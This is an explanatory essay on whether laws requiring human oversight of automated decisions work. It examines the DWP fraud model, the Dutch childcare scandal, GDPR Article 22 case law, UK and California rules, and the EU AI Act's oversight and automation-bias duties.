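# Does legally required human oversight of AI systems work?

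## What human oversight laws require and why their success is doubted

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person monitors the system in use and has the power to disregard, reverse or stop what it does. Many laws require this oversight when an AI system helps make serious decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit or how long someone stays in prison. Software can sort thousands of cases in the time an official takes to read one, and the official is meant to correct its errors. But researchers have spent decades studying people who supervise machines, and much of their work suggests that the official will often miss those errors.

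### An official and a flagged request

Universal Credit is the United Kingdom's main benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. New claimants who cannot pay their bills before the first payment arrives can ask for an advance and repay it later. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used to require every claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that applications then moved online and that within about eighteen months auditors suspected 100,000 fraudulent claims. DWP responded partly with a machine-learning model that picks out risky requests. It has used the model since May 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*.

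The model uses the details of a claim to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent. If neither the model nor any other fraud control flags the request, the money usually arrives the same day. If the model rates it as high risk, a DWP employee reviews the available information and approves or declines the request. In an answer to a member of parliament, printed in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department denied using AI models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation".

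The employee in this story is a reviewer, someone who checks an AI system's outputs. A reviewer's decision to depart from the system's output is called an override. An override corrects an error when the reviewer approves an honest request that the model flagged, but it introduces one when the reviewer approves a fraudster whom the model rightly flagged. The number of overrides therefore doesn't prove whether oversight is good or bad. There may be few overrides because the model was right.

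For flagged requests, DWP has a human in the loop, which means no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. If the model instead refused requests by itself while an employee monitored the refusals and stepped in when one looked wrong, the human would be on the loop. The difference matters most when the person's attention slips, because the machine's decision then stands by default if the human is on the loop, whereas a human in the loop must at least press a button, even if they do so without examining the case. Some writers add a third position. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places a human "over the loop" who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance.

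DWP relies heavily on its human reviewers. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department's assessment of whether the system treats people fairly, reports that the model flagged requests from non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as requests from UK nationals. Reviewers then refused about the same share of flagged requests in both groups. If the flags were equally accurate for both groups, the model wrongly flagged requests from non-UK nationals at more than twice the rate for UK nationals. The department decided to keep using the model while retraining it, and one of its main reasons was that a human always reviews the evidence and makes the decision, which it calls "the ultimate safeguard".

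There are some grounds for confidence in the safeguard. Reviewers do not see the risk score, and DWP does not tell them that the model sent the case. DWP also mixes in cases from a control group, so reviewers cannot assume that every case they receive is suspect. The pattern of refusals also suggests that reviewers do not simply refuse every request they receive. The model flagged claimants aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but the share of flagged requests that reviewers refused was only 0.58 times as large for the older group.

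However, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025 for the same system, lists required training as "N/A" and withholds the scale on which DWP uses the model. Trendall reports that officials rejected around 7,000 flagged requests over three years, but nobody outside the department can calculate an override rate without knowing how many requests the model flagged. DWP also counts a flag as correct when the reviewer refuses payment, so a reviewer who wrongly turns down an honest claimant makes the model look more accurate. Such figures can show that reviewers and the model disagree, but not which of them was right.

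In a Dutch case that went much worse, the tax authorities began using a model in 2013 to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being inaccurate. A civil servant had to review each flagged person manually but received no information about why the score was high, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The authorities suspended the benefits of people the model selected. The wider scandal, in which they falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, brought down the Dutch cabinet in 2021.

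Poor reviewing may not explain all of this. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) also blames harsh rules, under which a missing signature could lead to a demand for large repayments, and pressure on the authorities to seize enough money to cover the costs of their fraud detection. An attentive reviewer who applied those rules might have confirmed many of the same accusations. But the Dutch reviewers knew that the model had flagged someone, which invites deference, and they could not examine its reasons. DWP's reviewers cannot see the model's reasons either, but the department also hides the flag so that they will form their own view.

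### Three ways of writing a person into the law

DWP's arrangement is typical of what lawmakers have asked for. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found three approaches.

The most common approach, used in 20 policies, is to restrict decisions that are "solely" automated. The best-known example is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to such decisions when the effects on them are legal or similarly significant. An agency can avoid this type of restriction by adding a person to the process. How much that person must do depends on how strictly regulators and courts interpret "solely".

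Another 14 policies stress human discretion, which means that officials may take an algorithm's advice but must remain free to disagree with it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned this way in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, when sentencing, and said it expected them to exercise discretion in assessing each defendant's score. But allowing officials to disagree doesn't ensure that they consider doing so, and an observer can't tell whether a judge who goes along with every score weighed each one carefully or weighed none of them.

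The remaining seven require "meaningful" human input. For example, a law that Washington State passed in 2020 requires "meaningful human review" when a public agency uses facial recognition to make decisions with legal effects on people. The law defines this as review by trained individuals who have the authority to alter the decision. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) also lists Colorado's 2022 facial recognition law among the legal mandates for human oversight. These policies come closest to addressing the real problem, because they distinguish between a reviewer who does something and one who is merely present. But Washington's definition covers the reviewer's training and authority and sets no standard for how many wrong matches the reviewer has to catch. A well-trained person with full authority could satisfy it while missing most of them.

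Only about one policy in six, then, focuses mainly on the quality of the human contribution. The survey is also several years old, and the idea of human oversight has spread since. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act now requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, which *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets to mean that a human must be able to override the system, whether or not one is present. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) observes that a human in the loop is becoming the default answer in US federal and state proposals on government AI. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that DWP was testing another model, which would choose existing Universal Credit claims for review. The department gave the familiar assurance that staff will make all the decisions.

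### The argument for doubt

Critics of these laws do not all argue in the same way, but the core of their case has three premises:

1. The law permits risky systems because a person will catch their errors.
2. People who supervise automation do not reliably catch its errors.
3. Nothing else in the law makes up for the errors that they miss.

If all three premises are true, the protection is weaker than it appears. Each needs a different kind of evidence, and someone could accept one while rejecting another.

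Premise 1 is about legal reasoning, so the evidence for it is in statutes, judgments, official guidance, and the justifications that agencies publish when they adopt a system. One way to test it is to ask whether an agency's justification would still hold without the human reviewer. Without a reviewer, DWP would have a model that flags one group more than twice as often as another and refuses payment by itself, and it is hard to believe that the department would defend that in the same terms. The premise looks strongest for laws that restrict solely automated decisions, because under those laws adding a human can be enough to make a forbidden system permissible. It looks weaker for laws that make oversight one duty among many.

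Premise 2 is an empirical claim about people, and three terms describe the ways in which supervision tends to fail.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. A person may follow wrong advice, or may overlook a problem because the system did not flag it.

Rubber-stamping means approving an output without examining the case independently. Reviewers may do this even when they do not trust the system, for example because they have a hundred cases to clear by the end of the day.

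Out-of-the-loop effects are what happens to people who supervise a task instead of doing it. They lose track of the situation, they are slower to step in, and over time their own skill at the task declines. (The name is a little confusing, because these effects can also set in when there is formally a human in the loop.)

The three problems call for different remedies. DWP's practice of hiding the risk score is a sensible precaution against automation bias, at least the kind where people follow wrong advice. But it doesn't help a reviewer who is short of time, or help with frauds that the model rates as low risk, because reviewers see those requests only if another fraud control or the random sample picks them up.

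Experiments are one source of evidence on premise 2. Researchers give people a task and an automated aid, make the aid wrong in some cases, and count how often the participants notice. Because the researchers know the right answers, they can also compare the person and the machine together with either one alone. But the participants may not be professionals, and nobody loses a benefit if they get it wrong. Field records from courts, agencies and companies cover decisions with real stakes, but the right answer is often unknown, as with DWP's "correct" referrals. A good case for the premise would need both kinds of evidence.

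Premise 2 includes the word "reliably" because the claim is that reviewers catch fewer errors than the law depends on them to catch. Nobody claims that reviewers catch nothing, and a reviewer who finds a third of the errors is still worth having.

Assessing premise 3 means finding out what other safeguards laws and institutions provide (testing before use, audits, appeals, liability for harm) and whether they work in practice. DWP, for example, regularly analyses the model's fairness, and refused claimants can appeal in the normal way or ask for an advance again. Whether these safeguards make up for a reviewer's mistakes depends partly on whether the people affected know enough to complain. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that people need to know when an automated tool has played a part in a decision about them to exercise their rights. Premise 3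 is probably the easiest of the three to attack, since many laws contain other protections. A defender of the argument has to show that those protections are too weak or too little used to make up for reviewers' mistakes.

Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that claimants would be better off without reviewers, or that officials made fewer mistakes before the algorithm arrived. Green goes considerably further, arguing that people are unable to perform the oversight the policies ask of them, and that the policies do harm as a result by lending legitimacy to faulty and controversial algorithms, giving a false sense of security, and letting vendors and agencies escape accountability. Green would instead have agencies justify their systems with evidence before adopting them. The conclusion that the policies do harm needs a further premise, that agencies would adopt fewer bad systems,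 or take more care over them, if they could not point to a human reviewer. That is plausible, but laboratory experiments on reviewers cannot establish what governments would otherwise have done.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, who write about public benefits in the United States, are less pessimistic. They say human oversight is no panacea but maintain that it improves outcomes, limits bias and reduces the likelihood of harm. The only work they cite for this is Green's article, whose main finding is evidence against it. They also concede that there is little research on what oversight should look like in practice, and that it is not yet clear what training reviewers need. They expect oversight to work only where agencies give reviewers enough time, information and support to overturn the system's decisions. So they could accept premise 2 as a description of most reviewers today, but they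 would deny that it has to stay true.

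## When a decision counts as solely automated

The most common laws in Green's survey restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, so their reach depends heavily on how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as solely automated. Article 22 of the GDPR does not define "solely". European regulators and courts have been working out its meaning since the GDPR took effect in 2018, and lawmakers in the United Kingdom and California have recently written their own definitions.

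Suppose 300 people apply for a job. Software scores the applications and gives a recruiter a ranked list. The recruiter spends twenty seconds on each applicant before rejecting them or putting them through. The employer allows the recruiter to disagree with the ranking, but the recruiter never does.

### Article 22 step by step

An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023), a website about constitutional law, divides Article 22 of the GDPR into three conditions. An organisation must make a decision about an individual, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for that person or affect them to a similar degree. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment "without any human intervention". Rejecting a job applicant is therefore serious enough to count, so the dispute about the recruiter is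 over whether the rejection was solely automated.

If a decision meets all three conditions, the organisation may not take it unless an exception applies. Article 22 takes the form of a right, which might suggest that people have to invoke it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has instead read it as a prohibition in principle, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

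The three exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract with the person, decisions authorised by EU or national law, and decisions based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin.

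Article 22 provides for a human to reconsider an automated decision afterwards as a safeguard, but a human who takes part beforehand seems to remove the decision from Article 22, because it is no longer solely automated. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a guide for the public from the Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission, describes processing as automated where it happens "without human intervention". Taken literally, that would put the recruiter's decisions outside the rule, whether the recruiter spent two seconds on each name or twenty.

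The literal reading gives employers a reason to add a nominal reviewer. Without the recruiter, the employer would need an exception, and it might struggle to show that automation was necessary when a person could have read 300 applications. It would also need staff to hear objections and would have to give applicants meaningful information about the system's logic. Under the literal reading, the employer avoids all these duties by having a recruiter spend an hour and forty minutes on the applications. Paying the recruiter to read every application properly would cost far more and would not improve the employer's legal position. Applicants lose their right to have a person look at the decision because the recruiter counts as having already done so.

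The employer would no longer be bound by the rule designed for automated decisions, but would still have the GDPR's general duties of fairness and accuracy. The AI Act also has separate oversight rules for hiring systems.

### How regulators and courts responded

The Article 29 Working Party was the group of European data protection authorities that issued joint guidance before the GDPR took effect. In its guidelines on automated decisions, revised in February 2018, it warned that organisations could not avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Oversight had to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needed the authority and competence to change the decision, and had to consider all the relevant data. The group gave the example of someone who routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, which would not count as human involvement.

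The recruiter's case is much like that example, except that the recruiter has authority and might have stepped in if the ranking had been absurd. An employer could say that the recruiter agreed 300 times because the ranking was right 300 times. The employer would find it harder to show that the recruiter met the requirement to consider all the relevant data, since twenty seconds is hardly enough to read a CV.

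Dutch courts ruled on this question after Uber deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber argued that employees, not software, had made the decisions, and the Amsterdam District Court accepted this in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, finding that Uber had not shown that human involvement was much more than symbolic. In a parallel case about Ola, another ride-hailing company, the appeal court also found automated decisions that fell under Article 22. The Uber ruling is more relevant to the recruiter, because Uber's staff had a formal role and the court still asked what they had contributed.

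The most important judgment on Article 22 came eight months later, in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit information company involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the erasure of entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only sent information to its partners, who made the decisions.

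The German court hearing OQ's case saw that she might never get an explanation. If the lender alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give her the additional information about automated decisions that the GDPR requires, and the lender could not provide it because it didn't have it.

The CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The court reached this result without examining how carefully anyone at the lender had considered the application. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the court as saying that an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The court reasoned that treating the score as only a preparatory act would risk circumventing Article 22, according to a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across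 Sectors*. Because SCHUFA produces its scores automatically, a human at the lender gets involved only after the relevant decision.

If an outside company calculates the recruiter's ranking, the same reasoning probably applies, because a recruiter who never departs from a ranking draws on it about as strongly as anyone can. It is less clear whether the reasoning applies when the employer runs the software itself. The court was worried that when three parties are involved, the person affected might not get an explanation from either of the other two. That problem does not arise when the employer both produces the ranking and makes the final decision. A court could still extend the ruling, since the applicant is in much the same position either way.

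However, the SCHUFA approach is a crude measure of oversight. Loan officers who studied every file closely might still refuse almost everyone with a poor score because the score was accurate, yet the court's test would treat them like officers who never opened a file. That result is reasonable for a borrower who wants an explanation, but it leaves employers unsure what a reviewer must do for a decision not to count as solely automated.

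The EU's pending amendments don't settle that either, because the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 still does not define "solely". The proposal would rewrite Article 22 as a list of the circumstances in which organisations may take solely automated decisions. The three exceptions would stay, but a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. That would help the employer with 300 applicants, and give it less reason to use a nominal reviewer to avoid Article 22.

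### Three newer definitions

The UK and California have tried to describe the reviewer's job. The UK's amended version of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), now treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, interprets this phrase in a draft, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). California's privacy agency, the CPPA, has a three-part test of human involvement in the *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026). The state's new law on discipline and dismissal, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), differs from both.

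| | ICO draft guidance (UK) | CPPA regulations (California) | SB 947 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Any with legal or similarly significant effects | Finance, housing, education, work and healthcare | Discipline and dismissal |
| What the reviewer must know | The system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | How to interpret and use the output | Not specified |
| What the reviewer must examine | The data and factors behind the decision | The output and any other relevant information | The data behind the output, or other supporting information |
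| What power the reviewer has | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Authority to make or change the decision | The employer may not use an output that the reviewer finds wrong or cannot corroborate |
| Effect of a genuine review | The rules on automated decisions do not apply | The rules on automated decisions do not apply | The employer may use the output but must notify the employee |

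### The United Kingdom: meaningful involvement in each decision

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (DUAA) replaced the UK's Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026, and the new articles do not apply retroactively, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A similar definition covers the police and other law enforcement bodies under *Automated individual decision-making*, a part of the Data Protection Act 2018.

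The reform also lets an organisation take significant decisions by automated means alone, as long as it tells people about them, lets them make representations, and lets them obtain human intervention and contest the result. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that the ICO describes this as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". An employer therefore gains less from a sham reviewer than it did before, since automating a decision openly is usually lawful. The incentive remains for decisions that use sensitive data, because the law still forbids sole automation there unless special conditions apply, and adding a reviewer can make a forbidden system permissible.

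Article 22A adds that anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically. The ICO advises caution because profiles are often complex, which makes it difficult for reviewers to explain or challenge the outcome. The recruiter's ranking is a profile of this kind. By contrast, the ICO accepts that an HR manager is meaningfully involved when a clocking-in system flags an employee's repeated lateness and the manager reviews the records before issuing a warning. The manager can check whether the arrival times support a warning, but the recruiter would have to reconstruct why one applicant scored 71 and another 64.

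The ICO wants the human to apply its criteria to every decision before it takes effect. Checking a sample is not enough, because people whose decisions went unchecked would get no human involvement. Helping to design the system doesn't count as human involvement either. The employer should also keep a record of how the human took part.

The ICO has addressed a case close to the recruiter's in *Recruitment rewired*, a report based on evidence it gathered from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its chapter *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager whose software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review all the scores but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that these rejections are solely automated. In a contrasting example, a recruiter works from a ranked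 list but goes through all the scores, profiles and responses, can consult CVs, and weighs the software's recommendations before deciding on each person. The ICO counts that as meaningful involvement.

The recruiter has real authority, but twenty seconds per name is little more than a glance, and they can hardly have considered the material behind the ranking in that time. The answer might differ between applicants, because the ICO accepts that a single hiring process can include both solely automated decisions and decisions that are not. If the recruiter skimmed the CVs at the top of the list but looked only at the scores at the bottom, the applicants at the bottom would have the stronger claim to the safeguards.

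The recruiter's perfect record of agreement is weaker evidence of a solely automated decision than it looks. The ICO's central question is whether a human "can exercise real influence" over the decision, and someone who reads every application carefully has that influence even if they always agree with the ranking. An employer could also point out that the draft sets no minimum time for review. The UK test would probably still treat the recruiter's decisions as solely automated because of what the recruiter failed to read, but that could be hard to establish if the employer kept poor records.

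Most of the employers the ICO spoke to thought their tools merely supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that they were using them to make solely automated ones. These employers volunteered, and the ICO did not audit them, so its findings can't show how common the problem is across the economy. Volunteers may be more careful than average, in which case the problem would be more common among employers generally. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK HR and recruitment professionals in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

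This guidance is not settled law. It was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The ICO must later produce a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account. Article 22D also allows ministers, with Parliament's approval, to make regulations declaring whether particular kinds of case have meaningful human involvement. These regulations could protect the recruiter's applicants or clear the employer.

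### California: from "a primary factor" to three conditions

California's privacy agency first proposed a much wider rule. Its March 2024 draft (CPPA, 2024) covered software that generates a score which a human reviewer uses as "a primary factor" in a significant decision. That rule would have applied to the recruiter, and even to a far more careful one, because it depended on how much the score mattered to the decision, regardless of how well the human reviewed it.

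That November, the agency kept the broader approach in its *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), which also covered technology that substantially facilitates human decisions. In May 2025 it narrowed the definition to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decisions. Its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency wanted to focus on a higher-risk use, simplify implementation for businesses and align more closely with other jurisdictions. The agency also said it might revisit the definition.

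Under the final text, a business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if they meet all three conditions on knowledge, examination and authority. Merely clicking "reject" is therefore not enough, even though the agency's explanation says the rule targets use "without any human involvement".

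The recruiter clearly has the authority to change a decision and may well know how to use the ranking. The examination condition is harder to assess, because the reviewer must "review and analyze" both the output and "any other information that is relevant to make or change the decision". If the applications contain relevant facts that the ranking leaves out, the recruiter has to analyse those too, and twenty seconds looks inadequate. But the regulation doesn't specify how much analysis is enough, and an employer might argue that experienced recruiters routinely judge CVs quickly. Whether the recruiter passes the test therefore depends on how strictly this condition is read.

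Businesses have good reason to prefer the lenient reading. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* (2025) lists the duties of a business that uses the technology for a significant decision. The business must assess the risks beforehand, notify the people affected, let them opt out, and give them access to information about the system's logic and the outcome. If a human is sufficiently involved, the definition doesn't apply and neither do these duties, although other uses of personal data can still require a risk assessment. Even when a recruiter's human involvement is insufficient, job applicants may be unable to opt out, because the regulations contain a conditional exception for hiring.

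The duties of notice, opt-out and access begin on 1 January 2027, as the agency announced in *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The duty to assess risks has applied since the regulations took effect on 1 January 2026. These duties apply to businesses, not government agencies, so they would not cover a Californian benefits office that used a fraud model like DWP's.

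### SB 947: corroboration before dismissal

SB 947 covers public and private employers. It bans some uses of automated systems, such as inferring an employee's legally protected status, but its rules on human review and notice apply only when an employer disciplines or dismisses someone, so they don't cover the recruiter's applicants. The governor approved it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026) presented it as the first law of its kind in the United States.

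Suppose software ranks 300 warehouse workers by productivity, and a manager spends twenty seconds on each name before dismissing the bottom ten. SB 947 forbids the employer to rely "solely" on the software. If the employer relies on it "primarily", a human must corroborate the decision. The statute defines neither word, but a manager who never departs from the ranking is surely relying on it at least primarily.

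This middle category is the law's main improvement on Article 22, because employers still have duties after they add a reviewer. They must tell dismissed workers in writing that they primarily relied on an automated system and that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. Workers can then ask for a description of their own data that the system used. It is hard to prove how much a manager relied on the system, so once someone shows that the employer used one in a disciplinary decision, the employer must demonstrate either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, though they can also seek punitive damages and legal fees in court.

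The manager's twenty seconds would not count as corroboration if they looked only at the ranking. It might count if they opened the productivity data and saw that it matched, because the law lets a reviewer corroborate an output with the same data that produced it. If a worker ranked near the bottom because a faulty scanner missed half the packages they handled, the scanner's records would still match the ranking, and the manager could honestly confirm the result. A supervisor's evaluation or a conversation with colleagues might reveal the mistake, and the law lists both as acceptable evidence, but it doesn't require the manager to consult either. The dismissed worker may be the first person able to spot the error, after they receive the notice and ask to see the data.

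## Effective oversight under the EU AI Act

Under the GDPR, an employer can avoid the rules on automated decisions by giving its recruiter a real part in the decisions. This does not work under the EU's AI Act, which classes AI systems as high-risk according to their purpose. The high-risk purposes include hiring, education, migration and access to essential services. According to draft guidance from the European Commission, summarised by the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement cannot change a system's purpose and so does not affect its classification. The employer with 300 applicants therefore has a high-risk system that needs human oversight, even if its recruiter reads every CV.

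The Act splits responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. In the recruiter's case, the provider is the software company and the deployer is the employer. Article 14 mostly covers how the provider designs the system, and Article 26 covers what the deployer does with it.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* begins by requiring providers to design and build high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use.

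Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, from foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Any software company can foresee that a recruiter using its system may be hurried, so it arguably has to design for that. The paragraph also singles out risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. Oversight is therefore partly a backstop, and the Act relies on it less than a law that allows an otherwise forbidden system once a human reviewer is added.

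Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system, for example by blocking a rejection until the recruiter has opened the CV. It can also identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as having a colleague reread some of the rejected applications. The provider may use either type or both, so it has some room to rely mainly on written instructions to the deployer.

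Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system must enable a reviewer to do.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | What it could mean for the recruiter |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that the software handles unusual careers badly, and noticing if it suddenly rejects everyone from one university |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Knowing that a low score can colour how a CV reads |
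| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether 71 is meaningfully better than 64 |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Interviewing someone whom the software ranked 250th |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Pausing the screening before more rejections go out |

(Paragraph 5 adds a check by two people for certain biometric identification systems.)

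Paragraph 4 requires only that reviewers be "enabled" to oversee the system, "as appropriate and proportionate". Suppose the software wrongly puts twenty strong applicants at the bottom of the list. The recruiter understands its limits, can open every CV and has an override button, but corrects the ranking of only one of the twenty. The recruiter had all five abilities, but Article 14 doesn't settle whether the oversight was effective, because it sets no share of errors that a reviewer has to catch, no minimum time per case and no test that the reviewer or the system has to pass.

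Leaving this open is reasonable because the same article applies to hiring software and medical devices, and no single detection rate would suit both. But a standard is still needed, and for now companies largely set their own.

### What the deployer owes

*Article 26* of the AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. They must tell people when a listed system, such as hiring software, makes or helps make decisions about them. A deployer that has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

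A reviewer with too little time arguably lacks the necessary support. Spending ten minutes on each of the 300 applications would take fifty hours, compared with an hour and forty minutes at the recruiter's present speed. The employer could reply that Article 26 leaves it free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. But it must still support the reviewer, so an authority would have a decent case against twenty seconds per application, though it would have no minimum review time to cite. Some companies seem to aim for much less than adequate support. A commentary published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, remarks that teams point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough.

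Companies that breach provider or deployer duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million. But these fines deter less if nobody can say in advance what breaks the rule.

### A gate or a switch

Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the AI Act put the human at different points in the decision process. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares a human in the loop to a gate that every decision has to pass through, and a human on the loop to a switch that can change what the process does by default. For example, a recruiter who has to click "reject" before a rejection goes out is a gate, however little they read. If the software sends out rejections every evening unless the recruiter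 steps in, the recruiter is a switch.

Baum and Laux argue that Article 22 of the GDPR, as worded, requires only that a human be involved in the decision. They read Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and can intervene to reduce its risks substantially. A recruiter who rubber-stamps every rejection is involved in the decision but does not oversee the system. Baum and Laux conclude that well-implemented oversight under Article 14 may protect people better than the human involvement that Article 22 seems to require.

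This comparison is a little unfair to Article 22, because it compares the bare wording of the GDPR with a well-run version of the AI Act. Courts and regulators have held that a human's presence alone doesn't stop a decision from being "solely" automated, as an Amsterdam court did in a case against Uber. The power to override decisions is also no better than a duty to approve them if nobody reviews the decisions properly. If the recruiter never looks at the evening's rejections, those rejections are fully automated.

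Whether it is safer to have someone review each decision or supervise the process as a whole depends on what goes wrong. If hiring software misreads one woman's CV because of its unusual layout and ranks her 280th, a recruiter who has to read every application before deciding might well notice, but someone supervising the whole process probably wouldn't. If an update makes the software mark down everyone who has taken parental leave, the recruiter may find each low score plausible, while someone who monitors the pass rates could see the pattern and halt the system.

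So being able to correct the system is probably the better protection against faults that affect many cases, provided somebody does correct it. It does less for the woman with the misread CV. If the supervisor reviews decisions only after they have taken effect, on Baum and Laux's account the correction shapes only future decisions. Article 14 also gives her no right to have a person reconsider her case, whereas Article 22 often gives that right when a decision is solely automated.

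In practice, the same person often both makes the decisions and oversees the system. Article 14 mentions systems that make recommendations for people to decide on, and the person who decides may be the only one available to oversee the software. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, but warn that taking part in a process makes it harder to keep a critical distance from it. They suggest having someone independent review the overall patterns and having the system show where the reviewer's judgement departs from independent benchmarks. They don't think either measure removes the conflict.

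The employer must comply with both the AI Act and the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that a decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR when the AI Act's oversight duties are met. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU considered how much the final outcome depended on the score, and even a well-informed reviewer with full authority may follow the score almost every time.

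### Automation bias in the statute

Laux and Ruschemeier focus mainly on the duty to keep reviewers aware of automation bias. They know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one the AI Act names. They object that the duty falls on the wrong organisation, or at least that it should not fall on that organisation alone.

Psychological research links automation bias partly to the interface and the information it shows, which the provider controls, but also to workload, training, accountability for results and the social environment at work. The provider can do little about those. In hiring, for example, the employer decides whether to give one recruiter 300 applications and whether anyone will check the results. Yet the duty concerning awareness of automation bias appears only in Article 14, because the Act follows EU product safety law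 in focusing on the supplier.

Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26 can plausibly be read as imposing a matching duty on deployers, at least for the causes of automation bias that they control. This reading seems sensible, since a reviewer who has never heard of automation bias hardly has the training that Article 26 requires. But the article does not mention automation bias, and an employer facing a fine would use that in its defence.

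The duty also takes little effort to meet. A software company could put a line above every ranking to warn that scores can be wrong and that recruiters should use their own judgement, then claim to have enabled awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as merely giving notice. They reject that reading because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, and the word would mean nothing if nobody had to check whether the warning worked. Their reading fits the law's purpose better, but the narrower wording supports the provider, because a person can remain aware of a tendency without resisting it.

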